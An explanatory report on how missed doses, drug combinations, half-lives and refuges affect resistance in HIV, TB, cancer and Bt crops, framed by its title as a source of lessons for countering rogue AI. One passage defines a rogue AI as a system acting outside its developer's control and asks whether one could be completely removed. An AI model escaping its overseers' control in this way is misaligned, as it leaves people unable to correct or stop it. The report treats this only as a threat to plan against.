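# Adherence and coordination failures in resistance management, and what they suggest for action against rogue AI

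## What is resistance management, and why does it depend on people following it?

Resistance management means using a drug, pesticide or other countermeasure in a way meant to delay or prevent resistance to it. Resistance is an inherited ability to survive a countermeasure that used to work. Resistance to new antimicrobial drugs can become widespread within two or three years (Raymond, 2019, *Five rules for resistance management in the antibiotic apocalypse*), and no drug or management scheme has yet proved immune to it.

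Most resistance management depends on many people doing something inconvenient for a long time. Patients with HIV usually take a combination of drugs every day for life, and patients with tuberculosis (TB) take several drugs for months. In several countries, growers of Bt crops, which make insect-killing proteins from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis*, have had to keep part of their land free of those crops. Doctors use "adherence" for how far a patient takes the prescribed drugs, measured by the share of doses taken and the pattern of gaps. "Compliance" is the usual word for how far a farmer, a company or a state does what a rule or agreement requires.

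### How a countermeasure selects for resistance

Resistant variants often exist before anyone applies the countermeasure, because copying errors constantly produce them. HIV is an extreme case. According to *Modeling the within-host dynamics of HIV infection*, the virus makes about three errors for every 100,000 letters of genetic code it copies, and about two-thirds of these swap one letter for another. Its genome has almost 10,000 letters, so about one copy in five contains a swap. In a patient with chronic infection, the virus enters about a hundred million new cells a day, enough for every possible single-letter change, and many pairs of changes, to occur daily.

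Without a drug, a resistant mutant has no advantage and often grows more slowly than its relatives. A drug stops ordinary virus from multiplying while the mutant carries on, so the mutant's descendants become a larger share of the population, a process called selection. *Understanding patterns of HIV multi-drug resistance* (Feder, Harper and colleagues, 2021) recounts that resistance to the first HIV drugs evolved in nearly all treated patients within six months. It reproduces the record of one patient taking only zidovudine, whose virus fell below the detectable level and then came back from week 16 while the patient was still on the drug.

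Stopping the drug does not reliably reverse resistance. Ordinary virus usually outgrows resistant strains once treatment ends, but those strains remain as a small minority and can quickly dominate again if the patient restarts the same drugs, according to the National HIV Curriculum's *Evaluation and Management of Virologic Failure*, an online course for clinicians. Further mutations can also remove the handicap that resistance brings. Raymond therefore advises acting while resistance is still rare.

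### Why doctors combine drugs

The main method against resistance in HIV and TB is to give several drugs at once. Soyano, Brady-Nicholls and colleagues (2026), in *Eco-Evolutionary Thinking in Metastatic Breast Cancer*, give the arithmetic for cancer cells. If one cell in a million resists drug A, and one in a million independently resists drug B, then one in a trillion resists both. In a population of a hundred million cells, about a hundred would survive drug A alone, but the chance that even one would survive both drugs is about one in ten thousand.

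HIV treatment normally uses three drugs. Each is meant to be strong enough on its own to shrink the viral population, by keeping the average number of new cells that each infected cell infects below one. A virus that resists one drug still faces the other two, so its numbers cannot grow and it has little opportunity to acquire a second mutation.

The multiplication is valid only under three conditions. The two kinds of resistance have to be independent, which they are not if a single change, such as a pump that expels both drugs from the cell, protects against both. Resistance to each drug has to be rare at the start. In TB, earlier treatment with a single drug is a major risk factor for the failure of later combinations, because it has already made resistance to that drug common. The drugs also have to be present together for the whole of treatment, which depends on the patient taking them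 as prescribed.

Combinations are more useful in some settings than in others. Raymond cites a review of 171 clinical trials of antibiotics, in which combinations reduced the emergence of resistance from 5.6% to 3.1% of infections, a modest gain. Bacteria can also acquire ready-made resistance genes from one another, which the simple multiplication does not account for.

### The high-dose and refuge strategy

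Farmers protect Bt crops by a different method, which combines a high dose of toxin in the crop with a refuge, an area of non-Bt plants. An insect carries two copies of each gene, and the strategy works best when resistance is recessive, meaning that an insect needs two resistant copies to survive on the crop. *Refuges of conventional host plants counter dominant resistance of cotton bollworm* (Guan, Dai and colleagues, 2023) gives one resistant copy in a thousand as the usual upper limit for calling resistance rare. At that frequency, random mating produces about one insect in a million with two resistant copies. The high dose is meant to kill insects with only one. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) defines it in the *Bt Plant-Pesticides Biopesticides Registration Action Document* as 25 times the amount of toxin that kills susceptible insects. The refuge keeps many susceptible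 insects alive, so the rare survivors from the Bt field mostly mate with them. The offspring inherit a single resistant copy, and the crop kills them. Growers in the United States have to follow this strategy, and EPA's *Field Assessment of Insect Resistance Management (IRM) for Plant-Incorporated-Protectants (PIPs)* describes this as the first time the agency made resistance management part of a pesticide registration. However, EPA has acknowledged that most Bt traits are not high-dose for most caterpillar pests other than stalk borers, as DTN Progressive Farmer's *Bt Battle Strategy* (2019) reported.

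### Gaps in time, in components and in place

People can depart from such a plan in several ways, and the consequences differ.

When a patient misses doses, the drug level in the blood falls and can pass through a range in which resistant virus grows while ordinary virus grows more slowly or not at all. Researchers call this range the mutant selection window. The risk of resistance depends on the pattern of missed doses as well as their number, and patients who miss doses very often may not select for resistance at all.

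A gap in components occurs when one or more drugs are missing from a combination and the rest act without them. Clinics once gave pregnant women with HIV a single dose of one drug, nevirapine, to protect the baby. *‘Covering the tail’ after stopping efavirenz-based antiretroviral therapy* (Maartens, 2020) reports that a high proportion of these women developed nevirapine-resistant virus. Nevirapine leaves the body slowly, and a single mutation is enough to make the virus resistant to it. In two randomised trials, fewer women developed resistant virus when doctors added other drugs for a few days at most.

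The first kind of gap can turn into the second. Drugs in a combination often leave the body at different speeds, so a patient who stops all of them on the same day may have only one left in the blood a week later. Geretti, Fox and colleagues (2013), in *Sensitive Assessment of the Virologic Outcomes*, studied 132 patients who interrupted such combinations as part of a trial. About four weeks after stopping, 34 of 39 patients tested still had measurable amounts of the long-lasting drug efavirenz. At about eight weeks, 22 of 131 patients had virus with mutations that make it resistant to efavirenz and related drugs. The odds of having these mutations were more than seven times as high in patients with above-median drug levels, although the 95% confidence interval was very wide (1.5 to 38).

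Some doctors had tried to prevent this by continuing the shorter-lived drugs for a median of nine days after stopping the long-lasting one. This made little difference, as 8 of 46 of these patients had the mutations, compared with 13 of 62 who stopped everything at once. The comparison is weak because the doctors chose the method for each patient. Nine days may also have been too short for a drug that is still measurable after a month. Feder and colleagues suggest instead that the lone remaining drug may not be the cause. The virus also multiplies during an interruption, and resistant mutants can accumulate then and spread when treatment resumes.

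A drug can also end up alone because its partners do not reach some part of the body, such as the brain. Feder and colleagues simulated drugs that last for different lengths of time and drugs that reach different parts of the body, and found that neither model reproduced everything seen in patients. Oddly, both models imply that the drug that lasts longest or reaches furthest is the most exposed to resistance, because it is the one left without partners, and that the remedy is to improve the partners. In one trial consistent with this, doctors replaced a short-lived drug in a combination with one that lasted longer and penetrated better. After two years, 19 of 326 patients on the new combination had resistance, against 79 of 327 on the old one.

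A gap in place opens when some users or regions do not take part. Coverage is the share of places where the target can live that people treat with the countermeasure. Patients and staff carry bacteria between hospital wards, and Raymond notes that a scheme that varied the antibiotic from patient to patient worked much better in trials across a whole hospital than on a single ward. Only about two in five people with drug-resistant TB got treatment in 2024, according to WHO's *Tuberculosis* (2026). A place with no countermeasure does not select for resistance, because susceptible variants do at least as well there as resistant ones. But the target survives there, and a person with untreated drug-resistant TB can infect others.

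### Too little and too much

A refuge is an area where the plan requires growers to leave out the countermeasure. A patient who misses doses therefore uses too little of the countermeasure, while a farmer who skips the refuge uses too much. When many farmers do this, susceptible insects have too few places to breed. The phrase "partial uptake" is misleading unless one specifies what people are taking up, because partial uptake of HIV drugs is a problem doctors try to solve, whereas partial planting of Bt crops is the aim of the refuge rule. Spraying a refuge with insecticide is also over-use, since it kills the susceptible insects that the refuge is meant to preserve.

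The best evidence that planting less of a Bt crop can slow resistance comes from northern China, where Guan and colleagues followed the cotton bollworm for 15 years. A mutation that protects the insect against Bt cotton rose from a frequency of 0.1% in 2006 to 10% in 2016, and then stayed at 10% until 2020. Over the same period farmers cut back on cotton, which was the only Bt crop, and the effective share of non-Bt host plants rose from an average of 66% in 2007–2015 to 85% in 2016–2019. In simulations without any refuge effect, the mutation passed 75% within a year. The evidence is observational and supported by a model, but the team also checked whether insecticide spraying could explain the result and found that it had changed in the wrong direction to do so. Farmers switched crops for economic reasons, not to manage resistance, and in part of the region the switch brought more moths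 and more damage to other crops.

The two fields differ because they have different aims. HIV treatment tries to stop the virus from multiplying at all, and a virus that does not multiply produces no new mutants. Nobody expects a Bt crop to remove every bollworm from a region, so some insects will always survive to breed, and it matters which ones. Advanced cancer falls between the two. Soyano and colleagues describe the hypothesis that the highest tolerable dose can backfire in tumours that doctors cannot cure, because it kills the sensitive cells that compete with the resistant ones. In a small prostate cancer trial that paused treatment whenever the tumour shrank enough, the median time to progression was 27 months, against 14 to 16 months in earlier patients on continuous treatment. Comparisons with earlier patients are unreliable, but the hypothesis suggests that the choice between more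 and less treatment depends partly on whether complete removal is possible. Anyone who wants to apply these cases to a rogue AI, meaning an AI system that runs and acts outside the control of its developer or any other authorised person, must first ask whether it can be completely removed.

### Who pays and who gains

In HIV treatment, the same person bears most of the burden of adherence and receives most of the benefit. Patients have to take the tablets and put up with the side effects, and they fall ill if the drugs stop working. Some of the harm reaches others, because resistance that arises during one patient's treatment (acquired resistance) can be passed on to someone else (transmitted resistance). According to the National HIV Curriculum, an estimated 10 to 17% of new infections in high-income countries involve drug-resistant virus. This matters less now that many patients take integrase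 inhibitors, a class of drugs to which transmitted resistance is still rare.

TB patients also have a direct interest in being cured, but the cost can be more than a household can afford. WHO's *Costs faced by TB patients and their households* classes costs as catastrophic when they exceed 20% of a household's annual income or spending. The total covers medical bills, other direct expenses and indirect costs from the first symptoms to the end of treatment, so it includes more than the cost of adherence. Completing treatment also protects the people the patient would otherwise have infected, who pay none of these costs.

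A grower who plants a refuge loses yield to insects there this season, while the benefit arrives years later and goes to every grower in the area, because insects cross field boundaries. Carrière, Brown and colleagues (2019), in *Governing evolution*, therefore treat the susceptibility of pests as a common-pool resource, which all growers draw on and any one of them can help to deplete. A grower can profit by leaving the refuges to the neighbours. EPA's rules require seed companies to enforce refuge planting. A company must refuse to sell its own refuge-dependent Bt seed to a customer it finds out of compliance twice within five years, but the grower can still buy from a competitor.

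## When does partial treatment breed more resistance than full treatment or none?

The risk of resistance is often highest when a patient takes some doses of a drug but not all. A resistant virus gains nothing from its mutation if the patient takes no drugs, and if the patient takes every dose of a strong combination, the virus hardly multiplies and so produces few new mutants. A graph of the risk against the amount of drug therefore often looks like an upside-down U. This curve is the main reason to think that following a plan halfway can produce more resistance than not following it at all, but it depends on assumptions that are true of only some drugs.

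### The argument for an inverted U

Treatment reduces the supply of new mutants. According to the National HIV Curriculum, when a patient keeps the virus suppressed, it replicates too little for resistance mutations to occur at a significant frequency.

Treatment also affects how well a mutant does once it exists. Day and Read (2016), in *Does High-Dose Antimicrobial Chemotherapy Prevent the Evolution of Resistance?*, point out that the drug helps the mutant only by removing its competitors, which had been using up resources and provoking the immune system. Biologists call this competitive release. The more ordinary virus the drug removes, the more the mutant gains.

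Resistance emerges only if a mutant appears and then spreads, so the risk depends on how often mutants appear multiplied by how large an advantage they have. Without the drug, mutants appear but have no advantage. Under full suppression, a mutant would have a large advantage, but hardly any appear. The product is highest at intermediate levels of treatment, where some mutants appear and have some advantage.

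### A toy model

The numbers in this illustrative model do not describe any real drug. Let c be the share of prescribed doses that a patient takes. Suppose viral reproduction falls in a straight line from its normal level at c = 0 to nothing at c = 0.9, so that the share remaining is 1 − c/0.9. Suppose also that a mutant's advantage is proportional to c. The rate at which resistance develops is then proportional to c(1 − c/0.9).

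This gives a rate of 0.156 for a patient who takes 20% of doses and a peak of 0.225 for one who takes 45%. The rate falls to 0.089 at 80% and to zero at 90%. Raising adherence from 20% to 45% therefore increases a patient's risk of resistance, and raising it further to 80% greatly reduces that risk.

The peak moves towards full adherence if a resistant variant can still grow when the patient takes every dose. Total reproduction then falls more slowly, and the straight line would reach zero only at a value of c above 1, beyond full adherence. The peak is always at half that value. For example, if a third of normal reproduction continues at full adherence, the line would reach zero at c = 1.5, so the peak is at c = 0.75.

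| Share of doses taken (c) | Rate if reproduction stops at c = 0.9 | Rate if a third of reproduction continues at full adherence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 0.156 | 0.173 |
| 0.45 | 0.225 | 0.315 |
| 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| 0.80 | 0.089 | 0.373 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 0.360 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 0.333 |

If half of normal reproduction continues despite treatment, the risk of resistance rises with every additional dose and is highest at full adherence. Treating HIV with a single early drug came close to this, because resistant virus could grow no matter how carefully patients took their tablets.

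The threshold of 0.9 is arbitrary. *Adherence-resistance Relationships to Combination HIV Antiretroviral Therapy* explains that the minimum adherence needed to prevent the virus from evolving is lower for stronger drug combinations. The toy model also treats adherence as an average, although ten missed doses in a row have a different effect from ten scattered over several months.

### Why the highest dose is not always the safest

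Day and Read derive the curve from more general assumptions. They approximate the probability that resistance emerges as 1 − e^(−H), where the hazard H has two parts. The first covers mutants that arise during treatment. It is the rate at which mutants appear at each moment, multiplied by the chance that a new mutant escapes extinction, and summed over the whole course. The second covers mutants that were there before treatment, and depends on how many there were and how likely each one is to escape.

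At a high enough concentration, not even a resistant microbe can grow, so the hazard falls to zero. But doctors can only use doses between the smallest that works and the largest that patients tolerate. This range may cover only the rising side of the hazard curve, only the falling side, or the peak. Day and Read conclude that the best dose for preventing resistance is always at one end of the range, but can be at either.

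They illustrate this with two sets of simulated infections that differ only in how well the resistant strain tolerates the drug. In both sets, a concentration of 0.3 (in the model's units) halves the growth rate of the ordinary strain. In the first set, a concentration of 0.45 halves the growth rate of the resistant strain, and the highest tolerable dose was the best at preventing resistance. In the second set, halving the resistant strain's growth rate takes a concentration of 0.6, and the lowest effective dose was better. There, high doses led to few outbreaks of the resistant strain, but those outbreaks were very large. Low doses led to more outbreaks, most of them too small to matter clinically.

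Day and Read count modern HIV treatment among the cases where high doses are best, since a combination of drugs taken as prescribed can stop the virus from multiplying. A patient who misses doses moves back towards the intermediate level of treatment that breeds the most resistance.

They also reviewed the experimental literature and consider the inverted U arguably its most robust finding. Most of the support comes from laboratory cultures, and the curve is harder to observe in living animals. In *Effect of drug dose and timing of treatment*, an experiment on malaria in mice, higher doses did not reduce resistance. The researchers suspect that even higher doses would have, but they could not test this because the drug's solvent was toxic to the mice. If they are right, resistance does eventually fall as the dose rises, but only at doses of that drug too high to use.

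These experiments varied drug concentration, which is not the same as varying adherence. A patient who takes half the doses may have plenty of drug in the blood on some days and almost none on others.

### The mutant selection window

Drug levels rise after each dose and then fall, so the risk of resistance depends on how long they stay in the mutant selection window. In this range, the resistant mutant outgrows ordinary virus, and each cell it infects goes on to infect more than one other on average. Below the window, ordinary virus outgrows the mutant, because the mutation does more to slow the mutant's growth than to protect it from the drug. Above the window, the drug stops the mutant as well.

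The window can be wide for lenacapavir, an HIV drug that people can take as an injection every six months to prevent infection. According to the simulations in *Pharmacokinetics, pharmacodynamics, efficacy and drug resistance selection of injectable long-acting lenacapavir*, virus with the Q67H mutation outcompetes the ordinary virus at concentrations above 0.5 nanograms per millilitre, and only concentrations above 35.4, about 70 times higher, suppress it sufficiently. This mutant is dangerous partly because it keeps about 95% of the ordinary virus's ability to reproduce. Three other mutants have no window because, judging by laboratory measurements, they reproduce too poorly to sustain an infection even without the drug.

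*Quinolones*, a review of one family of antibiotics, reports that researchers have observed the window directly in bacteria, both in laboratory systems with fluctuating drug levels and in rabbits with *Staphylococcus aureus* infections. On the window hypothesis, killing all the ordinary bacteria is not enough to prevent resistance, because resistant mutants may already be present when treatment starts. The review contrasts this with an older view that it is enough, because dead bacteria cannot mutate.

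Some researchers have proposed keeping the drug above the upper limit of the window, so that a microbe would need two mutations at once to survive. Day and Read object that this rule accounts only for the supply of mutants and ignores competitive release. The rule works if the drug reaches every microbe at the intended level, but missed doses and uneven distribution in the body often prevent that. If a highly resistant mutant survives, the treatment has already removed its competitors. *Evolutionary epidemiology models to predict the dynamics of antibiotic resistance* adds that a resistant strain's growth rate also depends on how many other bacteria are present and on the immune response. A window measured in a laboratory may therefore have different limits in a patient.

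### Drugs that leave the body at different speeds

When a patient stops taking a combination of drugs, the drugs' half-lives determine how long the last remaining drug acts alone. A drug's half-life is the time its concentration takes to fall by half.

Suppose drug A has a half-life of 8 hours and drug B one of 48 hours, and a patient stops taking both when each is at 16 times the level needed to suppress ordinary virus. Each drug falls to that level after four half-lives, which is 32 hours for A and eight days for B, so B acts alone for almost a week. A mutant that tolerates 16 times as much of B as ordinary virus does can grow throughout that week.

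*Detection of Nonnucleoside Reverse-Transcriptase Inhibitor-Resistant HIV-1* (Hare, Mellors and colleagues) gives long half-lives as one reason why interrupting efavirenz or nevirapine, two drugs in the NNRTI class, is particularly risky. The same concern applies to newer injected drugs. If treatment fails in a patient who has ever had the long-acting combination of cabotegravir and rilpivirine, the National HIV Curriculum advises testing for resistance to integrase inhibitors, cabotegravir's class, however long ago the last injection was.

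A short period on one drug can also hasten more serious resistance. Shiri and Welte (2008), in *Transient antiretroviral therapy selecting for common HIV-1 mutations*, modelled the effects of a single dose of nevirapine. In their model, the drug temporarily increases the number of cells infected with virus that has one common mutation. A further mutation can occur in any of these cells, so rarer variants with several mutations appear sooner.

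The order in which resistance appears in patients fits this account. Feder and colleagues compared two drug combinations that included lamivudine. One trial combined it with stavudine and nelfinavir, which lose most of their effect within a day. In all 35 patients in that trial whose virus resisted a single drug, that drug was lamivudine. A South African study combined lamivudine with zidovudine and the long-lasting efavirenz. Of the 21 patients in that study whose virus resisted a single drug, 19 had resistance to efavirenz and two had resistance to lamivudine. Half-lives may not fully explain this, because efavirenz and similar drugs also tend to penetrate the body well, and doctors who tried to cover the period when efavirenz acts alone had little success.

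### The model of Rosenbloom and colleagues

In *Antiretroviral dynamics determines HIV evolution and predicts therapy outcome*, Rosenbloom, Hill and colleagues (2012) combined these ideas in a model of HIV treatment. They wanted to explain why the relationship between adherence and resistance differs so much between drug classes.

The model's inputs for each drug are its peak concentration, its half-life, the concentration that halves viral infection (the IC50) and the steepness of the dose-response curve. For each resistant mutant, the inputs are the mutation rate, how much the mutation reduces the virus's fitness and how it changes the dose-response curve. The simulated patient takes each dose with a fixed probability. Without drugs, each infected cell can infect ten others. Infected cells live for about a day on average, and 3,000 more become active each day from a reservoir of dormant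 cells that the drugs do not reach.

When missed doses lower a drug's concentration, the drug can lose more of its effect if its dose-response curve is steep. At a concentration x, the share of infection that continues is 1/(1 + (x/IC50)^m), where m is the steepness. Consider two hypothetical drugs, both at ten times their IC50, and a virus that spreads from each infected cell to ten others without treatment. With m = 1, about an eleventh of infection continues, so each infected cell infects 0.9 others and the virus slowly declines. With m = 3, about a thousandth continues, and each cell infects only 0.01 others. If missed doses then bring both drugs down to their IC50, half of infection continues in either case, and each cell infects five others.

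The model's clearest prediction is that when patients often miss doses of boosted protease inhibitors, treatment fails but the virus that returns is the ordinary, susceptible kind. Patients take these drugs with a second drug that keeps their level up. Boosted protease inhibitors have steep dose-response curves and short half-lives, so after a few missed doses they pass quickly from a level that stops even mutants to one that stops nothing, and resistant virus has little time to benefit. This explained why doctors had been finding no resistance in many patients whose treatment had failed.

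Drugs that lose their effect slowly, such as NNRTIs, give mutants more time. For combinations, the result depends on which drugs are paired. When Rosenbloom and colleagues simulated boosted darunavir, a protease inhibitor, with the integrase inhibitor raltegravir, treatment could fail with virus that resisted raltegravir but not darunavir. They also predicted that certain combinations in a single pill could prevent resistance at any level of adherence. A single pill stops patients from taking one drug and skipping another, although the drugs in it can still leave the body at different speeds. Even if the pill prevents resistance, treatment will fail in a patient who rarely takes it, because virus will remain in the blood.

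Alison Hill, one of the team, called the model "a prototype" in Harvard Gazette's *Forward thinking on HIV* (2012), and later work has only partly supported it. Feder and colleagues extended it to the combination of lamivudine, stavudine and nelfinavir, and simulated 1,500 patients for up to ten years, with adherence varying evenly from none to complete and occasional two-week interruptions. Treatment failed in 446 of the simulated patients. As in real patients, some failures involved no resistance, mutations often appeared one at a time, and resistance to lamivudine always came first.

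However, the simulation got the timing of resistance wrong. Nearly all the simulated resistance emerged in the first year, and 95.3% of simulated patients who got through that year without it kept the virus suppressed for the whole ten years. Among 2,692 real patients in British Columbia, the yearly risk of resistance was also highest in the first year, but it was still above zero after five years or more. In the simulation, later missed doses sometimes created conditions that favoured resistant mutants, but the viral population was by then so small that it rarely produced one before the patient resumed treatment. Real patients may miss doses in longer or more irregular runs than the model allows, so Feder and colleagues regard its assumptions about behaviour as one place to improve it.

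### When the curve has a different shape

The inverted U requires resistance to arise during treatment. If resistant mutants are already present, their supply no longer depends on how much the virus reproduces under the drug. In the toy model, the factor 1 − c/0.9 drops out, leaving only c, so the risk keeps rising up to full adherence, provided that the mutant can grow at full dose. A drug combination still protects the patient if the other drugs in it suppress these mutants.

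Such mutants are rarer when resistance reduces the virus's fitness more. Feder and colleagues start their simulations with each mutation at a frequency equal to its mutation rate divided by the fraction by which it reduces fitness. With a mutation rate of one in 10,000 and a 40% reduction in fitness, one virus in 4,000 would be resistant before the first dose.

A large loss of fitness from resistance also changes the curve. Suppose resistance lowers the mutant's fitness by 0.3 in the toy model, so that its advantage is c − 0.3 rather than c. It then loses to ordinary virus whenever the patient takes less than 30% of doses. The peak falls from 0.225 to 0.1 and moves from 45% of doses to 60%. If the loss is 0.9 or more, resistance does not spread at any level of adherence. Further mutations can restore some of that fitness, though, so this protection may not last.

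The argument also assumes that higher doses lead to fewer mutations, but some antimicrobial and cancer drugs may increase the mutation rate. Kuosmanen, Cairns and colleagues (2021), in *Drug-induced resistance evolution necessitates less aggressive treatment*, modelled this effect and found that the chance of a cure was highest at an intermediate dose, the opposite of what the inverted U would suggest.

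The average level of treatment can be misleading when some sites get full treatment and others get none. Suppose two-thirds of the sites where a target lives are at c = 0.9 in the toy model and one-third are at zero, for an average of 0.6. If every site were at 0.6, the rate of resistance would be 0.2. With this split it is zero, because the treated sites produce no mutants and mutants have no advantage at the untreated sites.

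This is true only while nothing moves between the sites. A mutant that arises by chance at an untreated site can move to a treated one, where it has no competitors. The mutant dies out if the treatment there is strong enough to stop it, and spreads otherwise.

Resistance emerges more readily in places with intermediate treatment. In another set of simulations, Feder and colleagues divided the body into three parts. All three drugs reached most of the body at full strength, lower amounts reached a region resembling the brain, and none reached a small sanctuary. Resistance to lamivudine continued to emerge for years. Resistance to stavudine and nelfinavir did not, because so little of either drug reached the brain-like region that resistance would have harmed the virus more than it helped. The simulated patients took every dose, so better adherence could not have prevented the resistance to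 lamivudine.

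## What did missed doses do to drug resistance in HIV?

In a Canadian study of more than a thousand HIV patients, the risk of resistance rose with adherence and then fell again, as the inverted U predicts. Other studies found that the curve differs between drug classes, and that one class produces little resistance at any level of adherence. All these results depend on how researchers estimated adherence, because they couldn't directly observe thousands of patients taking their tablets for years.

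### How researchers measured adherence

The cheapest way to measure adherence is to ask patients. *Adherence as a Predictor of the Development of Class-Specific Resistance Mutations* (von Wyl, Klimkait and colleagues, 2013) used interviews in which clinicians in Switzerland asked patients twice a year how often they had missed a dose in the past four weeks. People forget missed doses or don't like to admit them, so self-report tends to overstate adherence.

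Pharmacy refill records show how many months' supply a patient has collected. They do not depend on memory, but they also overstate adherence, because a patient can collect tablets and not take them. For an unannounced pill count, a researcher visits the patient's home without warning and counts the remaining tablets, so the patient cannot throw away the surplus first. The visits are expensive, and the count is wrong if the patient keeps some tablets elsewhere.

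Electronic pill bottles record the time of each opening, so they show the pattern of missed doses as well as average adherence. *Not All Missed Doses Are the Same* used them to study patients on NNRTIs and found that long interruptions predicted the return of the virus in people with low to moderate adherence.

Overstated adherence makes resistance appear to peak at a higher level of adherence than it does. If a patient who takes 85% of doses is recorded as taking all of them, any resistance in that patient is attributed to perfect adherence.

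### Where the risk peaked

Bangsberg, Porco and colleagues (2004), in *Modeling the HIV protease inhibitor adherence-resistance curve*, noted that nobody had yet confirmed in patients that the relationship between adherence and resistance followed an inverted U. They estimated the curve for protease inhibitors from how adherence affected the chance of suppressing the virus and the rate at which resistance mutations accumulated in patients taking those drugs. In their model, resistance developed fastest at 87% adherence and only modestly more slowly at 100%.

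That peak is at much higher adherence than the moderate level the standard view assumed. In the toy model of the previous section, a peak at 87% would mean that about 43% of normal viral reproduction continues even when the patient takes every dose. The figure is only illustrative, but it suggests that treatment often failed to suppress the virus. Bangsberg and colleagues also found that more potent treatment lowers the overall rate of resistance and moves the peak to lower adherence, as in the toy model. The exact position of the peak is uncertain. *Adherence to Antiretroviral Therapy* put the highest resistance to unboosted protease inhibitors at 70 to 80% adherence.

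The Canadian study had nearly complete refill records because British Columbia distributes HIV drugs free through a single programme. Harrigan, Hogg and colleagues (2005) studied 1,191 adults who started their first three-drug combination between August 1996 and September 1999, in *Predictors of HIV Drug-Resistance Mutations in a Large Antiretroviral-Naive Cohort*. They measured adherence as the share of the first year for which a patient had collected tablets. For up to 30 months, they tested every blood sample with a viral load (the amount of virus in the blood) above 1,000 copies per millilitre for resistance mutations. They found mutations in 298 patients, or 25%.

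Patients who collected 80 to 90% of their tablets developed detectable resistance at about four times the rate of those who collected less than 20% (a hazard ratio of 4.15). Among patients who collected at least 95%, the risk varied greatly with drug levels, which Harrigan and colleagues had measured in two blood samples from each patient's first year. Those whose levels were abnormally low both times developed resistance at 4.57 times the rate of the lowest refill group. Patients with consistently normal levels had a low risk, similar to that of patients who collected less than 40% of their tablets.

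The most likely explanation is that the first group collected tablets without taking all of them, although drug levels also vary between people for biological reasons. Only 30% of the patients had both near-perfect refills and normal drug levels. Refill records alone would have made full adherence look more dangerous than it was.

This is good evidence for an inverted U, but it has weaknesses. The team assumed that patients with viral loads below 1,000 had no resistance. This favours the most adherent patients, who are the most likely to suppress the virus, but the results were similar when the team included only patients whose virus they had tested. The study was also observational, so patients who missed doses may have differed from the rest in other ways that affect resistance. Patients who took few tablets were still in danger despite their low risk of resistance. Harrigan and colleagues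 had already shown that poor refills predict a decline in immune cells and death.

Another study had found that mutations accumulated even at 92 to 100% adherence. Harrigan and colleagues suggest this was because many of its patients had taken HIV drugs before. Such patients may already carry resistant virus.

### Why drug classes differ

Von Wyl and colleagues compared two drug classes, NNRTIs and boosted protease inhibitors. From more than 6,700 resistance tests in a national database, they selected tests from 314 patients who had recently started a class they had not taken before.

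| Reported adherence | New resistance mutations on an NNRTI combination | New resistance mutations on a boosted protease inhibitor combination |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 31 of 108 (29%) | 10 of 113 (9%) |
| 95–99% | 12 of 28 (43%) | 1 of 18 (6%) |
| Below 95% | 13 of 26 (50%) | 3 of 21 (14%) |

Among patients on NNRTIs, each step down in adherence multiplied the odds of resistance by 1.66 (95% confidence interval 1.04 to 2.67). Among 152 patients on boosted protease inhibitors, only four developed mutations against the protease inhibitor itself, and none of the four was in the lowest adherence group. Missed doses seem to have promoted resistance to a partner drug instead. Most patients also took lamivudine or the similar drug emtricitabine, and a single mutation can make HIV resistant to either. Among those who took one of these with a boosted protease inhibitor, this mutation appeared in 3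 of 18 patients with adherence below 95% and in 1 of 119 with higher adherence. These numbers are too small to estimate the effect reliably.

The Swiss study included only patients who had a resistance test during treatment, so its percentages are not the risks for everyone who took these drugs. Treatment failed in 78% of the NNRTI group and 47% of the other group, so part of the difference in resistance may reflect who was in the sample. The link between adherence and NNRTI resistance also disappeared in a smaller, more strictly selected group of patients. Only ten of the 314 patients reported taking less than 85% of their doses, too few to show whether the risk falls again at low adherence.

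A larger American study included more patients with low adherence. Gardner, Hullsiek and colleagues (2010), in *Antiretroviral Medication Adherence and Class-Specific Resistance in a Large Prospective Clinical Trial*, followed about 900 people starting treatment for the first time. According to aidsmap's *Adherence*, the risk of NNRTI resistance was 2.3 times as high at 80 to 99% adherence as at full adherence, and 6.5 times as high below 80%. Because these figures group everyone below 80% together, they would hide any drop in risk among patients who take very few doses.

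Gardner and colleagues found no link between adherence and resistance to protease inhibitors. Only 21% of the patients on protease inhibitors took boosted ones, so this result mostly concerns the older, unboosted drugs. It could still be consistent with the estimate by Bangsberg and colleagues, in which the risk of resistance changes little between 87% and 100% adherence. A study in which most patients take nearly all their doses might not detect so small a difference.

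Biology explains much of the contrast between the classes. A single mutation, K103N, makes the virus fully resistant to both efavirenz and nevirapine, and it accounted for about half or more of the new NNRTI mutations in the Swiss study. It barely slows the virus, so it often persists after the patient stops the drug. The long half-lives of these drugs add to the risk. Resistance to boosted protease inhibitors usually takes several mutations, and the virus has to keep multiplying in the presence of the drug to accumulate them. When patients miss doses of a boosted protease inhibitor, the virus that returns is usually not resistant, as the model of Rosenbloom and colleagues predicted.

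The Swiss viral loads fit this account. In patients on boosted protease inhibitors, viral load was about three times higher with each step down in adherence, so the drugs were still working when patients took them. In patients on NNRTIs, it was about the same at every level of adherence, probably because many patients' virus was already resistant. Von Wyl and colleagues conclude that better adherence can still help a patient whose boosted protease inhibitor is failing, but that doctors should replace a failing NNRTI combination immediately.

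### Would treating poor countries spread resistance?

Around 2000, when few people in Africa had access to combination treatment, some experts feared that providing it widely would produce an epidemic of resistant virus, because patients would miss doses and clinics would run out of drugs. In 2001 Harries and colleagues warned in *The Lancet* of "antiretroviral anarchy" in sub-Saharan Africa. There had been a similar argument in the United States, where some doctors withheld the drugs from patients they expected to miss doses. According to the Canadian figures, the patients who took the fewest tablets would have been among the least likely to develop resistance.

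The prediction that African patients would be worse at taking their tablets turned out to be wrong. In a 2006 *JAMA* paper, Mills and colleagues pooled studies of adherence and found that it was adequate in about 77% of patients in sub-Saharan Africa and 55% in North America. The studies defined and measured adherence in different ways, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but they did not support the prediction.

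Later results from Africa are consistent with this. *Patterns of HIV-1 viral load suppression and drug resistance* reports that in repeated surveys in Uganda, the share of participants with HIV whose virus was suppressed rose from 57.1% in 2014 to 90.3% in 2022, counting those who had never started treatment. Over the whole study period, the share of all participants, with or without HIV, who had unsuppressed virus fell more than fourfold, to 1.7%. That left far fewer people likely to pass on HIV, resistant or not.

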